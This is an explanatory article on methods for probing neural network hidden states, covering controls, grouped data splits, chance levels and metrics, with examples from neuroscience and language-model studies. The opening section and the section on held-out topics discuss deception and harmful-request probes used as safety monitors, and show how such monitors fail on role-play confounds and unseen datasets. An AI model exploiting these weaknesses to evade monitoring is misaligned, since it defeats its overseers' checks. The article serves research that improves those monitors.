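# Probing neural network hidden states: controls, baselines and interpreting probe accuracy

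## What a probe is and what its accuracy could mean

A probe is a small supervised model trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. The property might be a word's part of speech, the kind of object in a photograph, or whether a sentence is true. Researchers run many labelled inputs through the network, record the numbers it produces partway through, and fit the probe to those numbers while leaving the network unchanged. If the probe then predicts the property on new inputs, the activity carries some information about it. Neuroscientists have used the same method on brain recordings since the early 2000s, and they call the probe a decoder.

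Probing is easy to do, but the resulting accuracy is hard to interpret. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method for language models, Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell without another score to compare it with.

The answer matters in practice because safety researchers propose using probes as monitors. A probe takes little compute to run beside a large model, and in principle it could flag a deceptive answer or a harmful request even when the text looks innocent. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of neuroscience and AI interpretability, treat deception as a research problem that the two fields share. Suppose developers train a deception probe on transcripts in which every deceptive answer happens to come from a role-play prompt. The probe may score 99% by detecting role-play. As a monitor,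 it would raise alarms over harmless fiction and miss plain lies, and developers could not detect either failure from the 99% score.

### A probe for true and false statements

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." A language model splits each statement into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, or activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers. Poulis and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token, the full stop, because the model's attention mechanism can draw on the whole statement by that point. Each statement has a label *y*, 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

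A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and the function σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. A true statement with *h* = (1.5, 0.5) gets a sum of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. A false statement with *h* = (−0.5, 1) gets a sum of −2 and a probability of 0.12. If any probability above 0.5 counts as "true", the probe classifies both statements correctly.

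Training looks for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does in a study of whether hidden states distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The quantity to minimise over *N* training examples is then

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \alpha \lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

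where α sets the strength of the penalty.

A probe with 4,096 weights can usually separate a few hundred training statements perfectly under any labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, similarly warn neuroscientists that a decoder can do very well on its training data even when the brain responses contain no information about the stimulus. Researchers therefore set aside some statements as a test set and report held-out accuracy, the share of those statements that the probe classifies correctly.

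Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The researcher divides the statements into, say, five parts, trains the probe on four of them and tests it on the fifth. The researcher then repeats this with a new probe until each part has been the test set once, so every statement is tested on a probe that was not trained on it. The result is the average of the five scores.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, and from layer 4 onward the probes scored almost perfectly on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. A probe that had learned to tell whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way, since "not" turns a matching pair into a false statement. The near-perfect score at layer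 4 was therefore a poor guide to what the probe had learned. Probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones only in the middle layers.

### From brain scans to language models

Decoding began with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, trained classifiers on the pattern across many voxels while people looked at ten kinds of object. With twenty seconds of data, the classifiers could tell the kinds apart well above chance, and they worked equally well on sessions more than a week apart. Accuracy was highest when the input included lower visual areas, which process images at an early stage, and not only areas that specialise in objects.

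In *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) decoded the orientation of striped patterns that four people viewed at eight different angles. Individual voxels in the primary visual cortex turned out to have slight orientation biases. Researchers had assumed that orientation would average out because, as *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* explains, a single voxel there contains on the order of 40,000 neurons with mixed preferences. A linear decoder that pooled 400 voxels predicted the orientation with a typical error of 18 to 31 degrees, depending on the person, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing.

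Two of their precautions are still used. They tested the decoder on each scanning run after training it on all the others, because their processing made the samples within a run depend on one another. They also insisted on a linear decoder, which could not tell orientation from the raw pixels of the images, so its success on brain data had to come from the brain's own responses. A flexible nonlinear decoder could learn orientation filters from the pixels, and the researcher might then wrongly attribute the decoder's orientation selectivity to the brain.

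The idea reached artificial networks about a decade later. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, credit several groups working around 2016, while Belinkov finds forerunners in 2015 among classifiers trained on fixed word vectors. One of the 2016 papers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way.

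### Three claims behind one number

Researchers use a single accuracy figure to support three different claims. The weakest is that a property can be *read* from the activations, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict it on new items. Held-out accuracy measures this directly. A stronger claim is that the network has *computed* the property, meaning that it has made the property explicit rather than passing along something already plain in the input. The strongest is that the network *uses* the property, so that its output would change if that information changed.

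Papers easily shift between these meanings. Belinkov found papers that took good probe performance as a sign of quality, readability, extractability or usability, often without defining the term. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that separates truths from lies with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and interprets this as the model "determining the truth" in its early to middle steps. The accuracy supports the claim that truth can be read from that layer, but the evidence is mixed on whether the network has computed it there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicts truth at close to chance on most of the standard truth datasets, so the network must be adding knowledge of the world. However, Poulis and colleagues found that layer 12 of a closely related Llama model is in a transition, where two directions, one that reverses under negation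 and one that doesn't, explain about equal shares of the variation connected with truth.

Probe accuracy cannot establish that a model uses the information a probe decodes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials where a model had chosen the wrong answer from roughly 50 candidates. The probe recovered the right answer from the final layer 74% of the time, so the information was present but had not determined the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in human vision, where an object's category is decodable across broad parts of the visual system but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it. Showing that a model uses the information requires intervening on its activations. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) rightly treats probe accuracy only as a measure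 of decodability and makes no causal claims.

A low score may mean only that the network stores the property in a format too complex for a linear probe. Some of the papers that Belinkov quotes took low scores to mean that the network does not represent the property at all.

### Decoding from the retina

A standard example from neuroscience shows that a decoder can read a distinction from a part of the visual system that does not compute it. If someone sees one picture of a cat and one of a dog, the two pictures produce different patterns in the retina, and a decoder can tell them apart. This does not show that the retina recognises cats. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that using more pictures does not help if the decoder is trained and tested on the same ones. A more informative test uses pictures of new cats and dogs. A linear decoder should fail that test on the retina, where the two categories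 are not linearly separable, but could pass it on a later visual area where they are.

A decoder of unlimited power, however, could pass even on the retina, because it could do the recognising itself. Information theory explains why. The mutual information between a label *T* and a representation *R* is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once *R* is known. If half the statements are true, *H*(*T*) is one bit. Now let a statement *S* determine the activations *R*₁ of the first layer, and let these determine the activations *R*₂ of the second. The data-processing inequality gives

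$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R_1) \ge I(T;R_2)$$

As a network processes a statement, it can lose information about the label but can't add any. Any information about the label that a probe finds in a deep layer was therefore already present in the statement and in the earlier layers.

Each layer is computed from the one before it, so a layer as a whole cannot gain information about the input. The hidden state of a single token can, because attention can move information into it from other tokens. In the city statements, the last token is always a full stop, so before the first layer its hidden state is identical for every statement and contains no information about truth. If a probe on that token becomes more accurate over the next few layers, the rise may therefore reflect information arriving from other tokens, without any new computation about truth.

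Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the inequality to its conclusion. If no two inputs share a hidden state, which is a mild assumption, then nothing is lost either, and the hidden states of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They doubted on this ground whether probing for linguistic properties is a well-founded enterprise. They also argued against simple probes. The average log loss of a probe, *H*<sub>q</sub>(*T* | *R*), sets a lower bound on the mutual information:

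$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

If a probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits on balanced true and false statements, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a statement is true. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so anyone estimating mutual information should use the best probe available, however complex.

The theorem is sound, but there is disagreement about what probing is for. *Conditional probing* (2021) draws the opposite conclusion from the same inequality, that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that processing noisy data can make it more useful even though it adds no information. Alain and Bengio had already illustrated this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as the raw bytes of the file. The bytes contain at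 least as much information, but a person could recognise the lion only from the picture. This seems the better view, because it explains why probe error in ResNet-50 falls with depth even though information cannot grow. The later layers put the information into a form that a linear probe can exploit. An accuracy figure therefore can't be interpreted without a description of the probe, and "truth is readable" always means that it is readable by a probe of that kind.

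### Decoding, encoding and the purpose of the probe

A decoder predicts the property from the activations, while an encoding model predicts the activations from a description of the input. For the city statements, an encoding model would try to predict each of the 4,096 activations from features such as truth, the presence of "not", the country and the length of the sentence. Ivanova and colleagues point out that decoders ignore every source of variation except the one of interest, whereas encoding models show how much of the total variation a set of features explains. A probe could decode truth perfectly even if truth accounted for one per cent of the variation in the hidden state.

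Kriegeskorte and Douglas favour encoding models for testing theories of the brain because they run in the causal direction, from stimulus to response. This advantage is smaller for an artificial network, which is already a perfect encoding model of itself. The open question there is whether a simpler description does nearly as well. They also warn against reading meaning into the weights of either encoding or decoding models. If one voxel carries a signal plus noise, and its neighbour carries only the same noise, a linear decoder will give the neighbour a large negative weight to cancel the noise. Similarly, a truth probe may give a large weight to an activation that has nothing to do with truth.

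The right design depends on the purpose, and Ivanova and colleagues distinguish five.

| Goal | Question | Suitable probe |
|---|---|---|
| Feature predictability | Can any mapping predict the property from the activations? | Decoder of any complexity |
| Comparing feature sets | Which of two descriptions fits the activations better? | Encoding model |
| Guiding interventions | Which activity patterns should an experimenter remove or alter? | Either |
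| Feature usability | Could later parts of the network easily extract the property? | Decoder that imitates the next stage, often linear |
| Emergent structure | In what form does the network organise the property? | Either, with the simplest form that fits |

A monitor for harmful requests belongs in the first row. Its makers can use any probe that keeps working on the requests the monitor will receive in deployment. The claim that a model has a linear "truth direction" belongs in the last row. There the hypothesis specifies the form of the probe, so a complex probe would not test it. Choosing a probe is hardest for the fourth row. Researchers often use a linear probe to approximate the information the next stage can use, but Ivanova and colleagues note that most transformations between the layers of a language network are nonlinear.

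### Rival explanations of a high score

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, says that a probe can score well without detecting the property by picking up something correlated with it or, if the probe is expressive enough, by exploiting noise. The fuller list below has six entries, and it makes sense to check them in order because a failure near the top makes the later checks pointless. None of these checks tests whether the network uses what the probe reads, so a probe can pass all six while reading something that later layers ignore.

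1. Leaked data. If the training set contains "The city of Paris is in France" and the test set contains a rewording of it, the probe can succeed by recognising the sentence.
2. Chance. On 40 statements, half of them true, a tossed coin gets 24 or more right about 13 times in 100. On a set that is 80% true, a probe that always answers "true" scores 80%.
3. A confounding variable. Suppose whoever wrote the false statements tended to pick obscure countries. The probe may then be reading how rare a name is.
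4. The probe's own learning. An expressive probe can memorise its way to a good score, which researchers measure with control tasks, where the labels are random.
5. The architecture. Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights, before any training, already made handwritten digits easier for a linear probe to classify.
6. Plain cues in the input. If a simple count of words and short phrases predicts the label about as well as the probe does, the score gives no reason to credit the network with anything.

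## Splitting the data so that the test is fair

Held-out accuracy is a fair measure only if the test examples are independent of the training examples. Removing exact duplicates across the two sets isn't enough, because a reworded training statement probably has a hidden state close to that of the original. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, defines leakage as information that reaches the model during development but would be unavailable when the model makes the prediction it is meant for. By that definition, whether a split is fair depends on what the probe will be used for.

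### How separate examples stay connected

A dataset can have far fewer independent items than rows. This happens when a neuroscientist shows one picture many times, or when a language model researcher takes hundreds of tokens from one document, rewrites a statement in several styles, or fills one template with many names.

Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, demonstrated the problem with simulated fMRI recordings of pure noise. The simulated subject alternated between two conditions in 32-second blocks, but the neural activity was unrelated to the condition. Because the fMRI signal changes slowly, recordings made close together in time resemble each other, and they usually come from the same block and carry the same label. A linear decoder trained on a random 80% of the time points therefore scored well above chance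 (50%) on the rest. Scores were most inflated with many voxels and few time points. When they trained on some blocks and tested on others, the median score returned to 50%.

Tokens from one document, like time points from one block, are not independent. They share context through the model's attention, and they also share a label if it applies to the whole document, such as whether its narrator is lying. A fair split therefore puts each document entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

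Exact copies can cause the same problem. As a control, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish two models fine-tuned on random portions of data unrelated to honesty. The probe should have performed near chance, but its AUROC was close to 1. (AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Some activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping all copies of a vector in the same fold removed the leak.

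Leakage can also lower a score. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrected two earlier results of this kind. The probes predicted which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. For the first probe, each pair of replies supplied two rows, the difference between their hidden states and the same difference with the sign reversed. A linear probe without a constant term that classifies one row correctly also classifies the other correctly, so a random split leaked many of the answers. The probe's score fell from 84.5% to 61.5% after Kirin split the data by pair and fixed a separate error that had cut off the ends of long conversations.

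Kirin's second probe judged one reply at a time and scored 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. The two shared the whole conversation up to the final reply but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to predict the label it had learned from the other reply, which was wrong. Kirin had originally published this low score as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. When both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the split, the probe scored 54.9%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same pattern in another paired dataset, where accuracy at one layer was 24% with rows split at random and 56% with pairs kept together. A score well below chance is a good reason to check how the data was split.

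### Seventy-two images, shown seventy-two times

The most thorough measurement of this problem comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examines a public dataset from Stanford University. Ten people looked at 72 images, twelve from each of six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, natural objects such as fruit, and artificial objects. Each person saw every image 72 times, giving 5,184 recordings per person. The decoder has to identify the image's category from a single recording.

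Kilgallen and colleagues found 19 papers that had used the dataset for this task, including the study that introduced it. Eighteen trained and tested their decoders on responses to the same images, and the other described its procedure too vaguely to tell. Most used ten-fold cross-validation on the recordings, so a decoder trained on about 65 responses to each image and was tested on the other seven or so. It could score well by recognising the 72 images and remembering their categories, without learning what faces have in common.

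To measure the effect, Kilgallen and colleagues tested each trained decoder on two sets of recordings. In each of twelve folds, they held out one image per category, six in all, along with six responses to each of the other 66 images. They trained the decoder on the remaining 66 responses to each of those 66 images. One test set contained the held-out responses to the familiar images, and the other contained responses to the six new images. Each set had 396 recordings, and every image was new in one fold. Because they tested the same decoder on both sets, differences in training could not explain a gap between its two scores.

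They then repeated the experiment with meaningless labels. They sorted the 72 images into twelve "pseudocategories", each with one image from every real category, so that images in the same pseudocategory had no more in common than images in different ones. Language-model researchers use similar labels in control tasks that measure memorisation. Here are the results for five of the fourteen decoders, as percentages averaged over the ten people.

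| Decoder | Real categories, familiar images | Real categories, new images | Pseudo-categories, familiar images | Pseudo-categories, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADCNN (convolutional network) | 51.3 | 43.3 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| EEGCT-Slim (convolutional transformer) | 50.2 | 42.8 | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| Logistic regression | 43.8 | 38.1 | 14.7 | 8.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (original study) | 39.8 | 35.4 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
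| Nearest neighbours | 25.5 | 24.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

On the real categories, all fourteen decoders did significantly better with familiar images but still beat chance on new ones, so EEG recordings carry some information about object category. On the pseudocategories, thirteen of the fourteen scored significantly above chance with familiar images and none did with new ones. ADCNN's 19.5% can only have come from recognising individual images. Kilgallen and colleagues point out that a study with the same design could show people photographs of faces and appear to decode the star sign of the person in each picture.

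The inflation grew by about 0.26 points for each extra point of accuracy on familiar images, so roughly a quarter of a stronger decoder's apparent lead was spurious. Without the confound, ADCNN's lead over the original study's linear method shrinks from 11.4 points to 8.0. That is still substantial, so Kilgallen and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that all later progress over the original study appears to vanish. The inflation may do more lasting damage to comparisons between categories, because it ranged from 2.0 points for human faces to 7.7 for artificial objects, and the original study had used its decoder's mistakes to infer which categories the brain represents as similar.

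### Grouping, balancing and choosing settings

Before splitting the data, the researcher has to decide what should be new about a test example, which depends on the claim. Testing whether a decoder reads object categories requires new images, and testing whether a probe reads preferences requires new pairs. All rows from the same item, including translations, form a group that goes entirely into training or entirely into testing. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained separate probes on the Chinese and English versions of its scenarios so that no probe could train on a translation of a test scenario.

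Researchers can easily split by the wrong group. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a text corpus with an evaluation split that held out whole families of examples. No text appeared twice, yet every one of the 114,321 evaluation rows contained a phrase from the training set, and that phrase indicated the label. The software had recorded this overlap in a field from the start, but nobody had read it. Occasionally the label rules out the natural grouping. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) used different speakers for training and testing in every task except naming the speaker, since a probe can't name someone absent from its training data. The score on that task applies only to known speakers.

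The next step is to divide the groups into folds so that each fold has about the same mix of classes and each group is in the test set exactly once. Without the balance, a probe that favours the more common class could score too high or too low on some folds. Testing every group once keeps the result from depending on which groups are chosen for a single test set. When groups are scarce, Kilgallen and colleagues suggest holding out one group per class at a time, which leaves as much variety as possible for training.

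The Python library scikit-learn provides StratifiedGroupKFold for this. The simpler GroupKFold assigns groups to folds by size, so shuffling the rows does not produce fresh splits for repeating the analysis. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) shuffled one dataset ten times and got the same folds every time.

Kirin recommends a final check, which takes one line of code, that no group has rows on both sides of the split. Searching for identical activation vectors is also worthwhile, since copies may come from rows that nobody thought to group. The researcher should keep the group identifiers, because a permutation test has to respect the same groups when it shuffles the labels.

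Researchers also have to choose the layer and the penalty strength α without using the test set. If none of a model's 32 layers carries any information about the label, each layer's accuracy on a test set of 100 balanced statements varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the 32 scores were independent, the best would average about 60%, which could be mistaken for evidence that the layer encodes the label. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of twelve layers with a layer chosen on other data and found average differences of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. The risk of inflated accuracy grows with smaller test sets and more settings to choose from. Kilgallen and colleagues rebuilt decoders from seven of the affected papers and found that the settings in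 all but two of the papers had been tuned on the test set.

Nested cross-validation solves this with two loops. The outer loop holds out each fold in turn for testing. An inner loop cross-validates every combination of layer and penalty on the remaining folds and selects the one with the best average score. The researcher then trains a probe with that combination on all the remaining folds and tests it once on the held-out fold. The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the average test score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than a probe at one particular layer.

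The inner folds need grouping too. Kilgallen and colleagues grouped only the outer folds, as did *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes language models for the correctness of their answers. This doesn't leak test items, so it can't inflate the final score, but the inner loop may select settings that help the probe recognise familiar items. Accuracy on new items could then be lower than the method can achieve. An alternative that takes less computation than nesting is to choose the layer by grouped cross-validation on the training data and keep a separate test set for the final evaluation, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did with paired examples.

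### A worked split for statements about cities

Suppose a researcher wants to test a truth probe on 40 countries with five cities each. For each city, the researcher writes a true and a false statement in each of four wordings: "The city of Paris is in France", "Paris is a city in France", "France is home to the city of Paris" and "You will find Paris in France". The false versions replace France with Japan. The resulting 1,600 statements, half of them true, cover only 200 cities.

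With five random folds, more than 99% of the test statements would have at least one rewording with the same label in the training set. Grouping by city prevents this by keeping all eight statements about a city in the same fold. Each fold then holds 40 cities, and its classes are balanced because every city has four true statements and four false ones.

The countries still appear on both sides of the split. If the false statements lean heavily on a few well-known countries, the probe could learn to answer "false" whenever Japan appears, and this would work equally well on new cities. Grouping by country is awkward because "Paris is in Japan" involves two countries, France and Japan. The simplest solution is to divide the countries into five sets of eight before writing any false statements, and to take each false country from the same set as the true one. For an existing dataset, the researcher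 can delete statements whose two countries fall on different sides of the split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) did this with pairs of related words, discarding every pair with one word in the training vocabulary and the other in the test vocabulary.

Finally, the researcher can also hold out a wording by training on three of the four wordings and testing on the fourth, always with countries that are not in the training set.

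| Split | Training statements | Test statements | New in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,280 | 320 | Only the exact string |
| By city | 1,280 | 320 | City |
| By country | 1,280 | 320 | City and country |
| By country and wording | 960 | 80 | City, country and wording |

The last design needs 20 rounds, one for each combination of country set and wording, and together they test every statement once. Its four wordings are all affirmative, so it would still miss the failure Poulis and colleagues found, in which probes' predictions were reversed on negated statements. To detect this failure, the researcher would have to include negated statements and hold them out in turn.

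For the split by country, each outer round of nested cross-validation would leave four sets of countries for training. The inner loop would train on three of them and validate on the fourth, repeating until each set has been used once for validation. With 32 layers and five penalty strengths there are 160 settings, so each outer round takes 640 inner fits and one final fit, or 3,205 fits over the five rounds. This is feasible for a linear probe on 1,280 examples.

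### Holding out whole topics and sources

A similarly constructed medical dataset shows how far a truth probe's score falls as the test data become less like the training data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 exam questions with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every combination in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100, keeping both answers to each question in the same split. The average AUROC across four language models was 0.775.

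On the same 100 questions in the other three styles, it fell by 0.095. Testing on medical specialties absent from training lowered it by only 0.031. The largest drops came on questions from other exam collections, 0.12 for one and 0.21 for another, which left the probes barely above chance on the second. Rewriting 100 questions from that second collection in the format of the training exam made no difference, so Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way its wrong answers were written caused the drop. They picked the best layer for each style using the test questions themselves, so the 0.775 is probably a little high. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the drop between styles ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, still smaller than the 0.21 drop on the second collection.

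Safety monitors face a harder version of this test, because the prompts they receive in deployment don't come from any training dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 105,000 examples from 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in an email. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

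Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on unseen datasets, because accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. On one of these, it fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when the probe was trained without any data from that dataset.

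The average also does not show how much the probe's performance varied between held-out datasets. Fomin's probe caught 99% of the attacks in one and 43% of the harmful requests in another. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the exercise with 29 datasets and several kinds of probe. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point across ordinary folds and 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets. Anyone judging such a monitor should therefore ask for its score on each held-out dataset.

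Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found a similar drop in probes that grade language learners' essays. Average agreement with the official grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 to 0.379 when the probes graded essays from a collection they had not been trained on. Their lead over a simple model that used only the lengths of texts, sentences and words shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Each collection had its own language, essay topics and spread of grades, and the probes had evidently relied on these.

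A fall of this kind can happen even if the network has a general representation of the property, because the training data may have been too narrow for the probe to find it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying scored well below chance on ordinary true and false statements, with an AUROC of about 0.28, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. The second result is weaker evidence of a general representation than success on an unseen kind would be, because a linear probe with thousands of weights may be able to combine several separate cues into one direction.

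Some probes still perform well when the data is split more strictly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors planted in written solutions to problems. Keeping all the variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models, and probes trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91.

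## Finding the chance level

Once the split is fair, the researcher needs to know what score the probe would get if the activations carried no information about the label. This is usually taken to be one divided by the number of classes, or 50% for two. Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *BCI Classification Performance Calculator* gives this formula for classes of equal size. Many probing datasets have classes of unequal size because the labels come from the model's own behaviour.

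Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. It answered 402 wrongly and refused to answer 147. Kazei then trained probes to predict, from the hidden state just before the first word of the reply, which of these two outcomes would follow. A probe that received only a two-number summary of the hidden state scored 86.9%. A probe that always predicts "wrong answer" would score 402/549, or 73.2%, so the two-number probe's lead is about 14 points, rather than the 37 points obtained by comparing it with 50%.

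A linear probe can easily reach this majority-class score by setting its weights near zero, so that the constant *b* determines the prediction. *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* describes a classifier for breast cancer data that averaged 72.7% by putting every sample in the same class.

A third candidate for chance is the expected accuracy of guessing each label at random, as often as it occurs in the training data. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space* gives this as *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of one of the two classes. On Kazei's data this is 61%. The majority-class score is the better reference because it is the highest expected accuracy a probe can reach without using the activations.

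### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

A confusion matrix shows what a single accuracy figure hides. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* reports decoders that judge from EEG whether an error has just occurred, which was the case in 20% of trials. One decoder was right on 57.4% of error trials and 94.9% of the others. Scaled to 1,000 trials, its results look like this:

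| | Decoder answers "error" | Decoder answers "no error" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 error trials | 115 | 85 | 57.5% |
| 800 other trials | 41 | 759 | 94.9% |

The decoder is right on 874 trials, an accuracy of 87.4%, against 80% for always answering "no error". Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares correct in each class:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{115}{200} + \frac{759}{800}\right) = 76.2\%$$

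A second decoder in the same comparison was right on 76.6% of error trials and 89.3% of the others. Its overall accuracy is slightly lower, at 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at 83.0%. Selecting by raw accuracy would therefore favor the first decoder, which misses 43% of the errors, over the second, which misses 23%.

For two classes, the chance level of balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the class sizes. A probe that ignores the activations and predicts "yes" with probability *q* gets a share *q* of the positive examples and 1 − *q* of the negative examples right, so its balanced accuracy averages to 50%. Having the same chance level makes it easier to compare properties with different class sizes. *Forecasting mental states in schizophrenia using digital phenotyping data* predicted ten mental states and found that greater class imbalance was correlated with higher raw accuracy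 (0.72) but lower balanced accuracy (−0.56).

Researchers can also remove the imbalance from the data. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) discards examples of the more common class until the two classes are the same size, which lowers the majority-class score to 50%. This also shrinks the dataset, and would reduce Kazei's 549 examples to 294.

Both kinds of accuracy depend on the threshold at which the probe switches from "no" to "yes". AUROC does not. With *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ for the scores of a random positive and a random negative example, and ties counted as half, its formula is

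$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Suppose a truth probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in four of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

When one class is rare, a probe may give every positive example a score of 0.4 and every negative one 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every example as negative, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models for the decision to intervene in a conversation, uses AUROC as its main measure for this reason. For the best layer, Kazei reports a balanced accuracy of 87.4% and an AUROC of 0.944, so that probe was not simply predicting the majority class.

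Neither figure shows how many of a monitor's alarms will be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, but 495 of its 585 alarms are false.

### Probes that predict a number

Some probes predict a quantity, such as the year of an event. The equivalent of the majority-class score is then the error of a constant prediction. For squared error, the best constant is the mean of the training labels, and for absolute error it is the median. The usual measure, *R*², builds in a comparison of this kind:

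$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction for example *i* and *ȳ* is the mean of the test labels. If the years in the test set have a standard deviation of 20 and the probe's root-mean-square error is 15 years, *R*² is 1 − 225/400, or 0.44. A constant predictor has to use the training mean, which usually differs a little from the test mean, so on new data it scores slightly below zero. A probe that has fitted noise can score far below zero.

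### How far luck can carry a score

On any finite test set, a probe that knows nothing will sometimes beat the chance level. If each of *n* answers is an independent guess with probability *p* of being right, the probability of at least *k* correct answers is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

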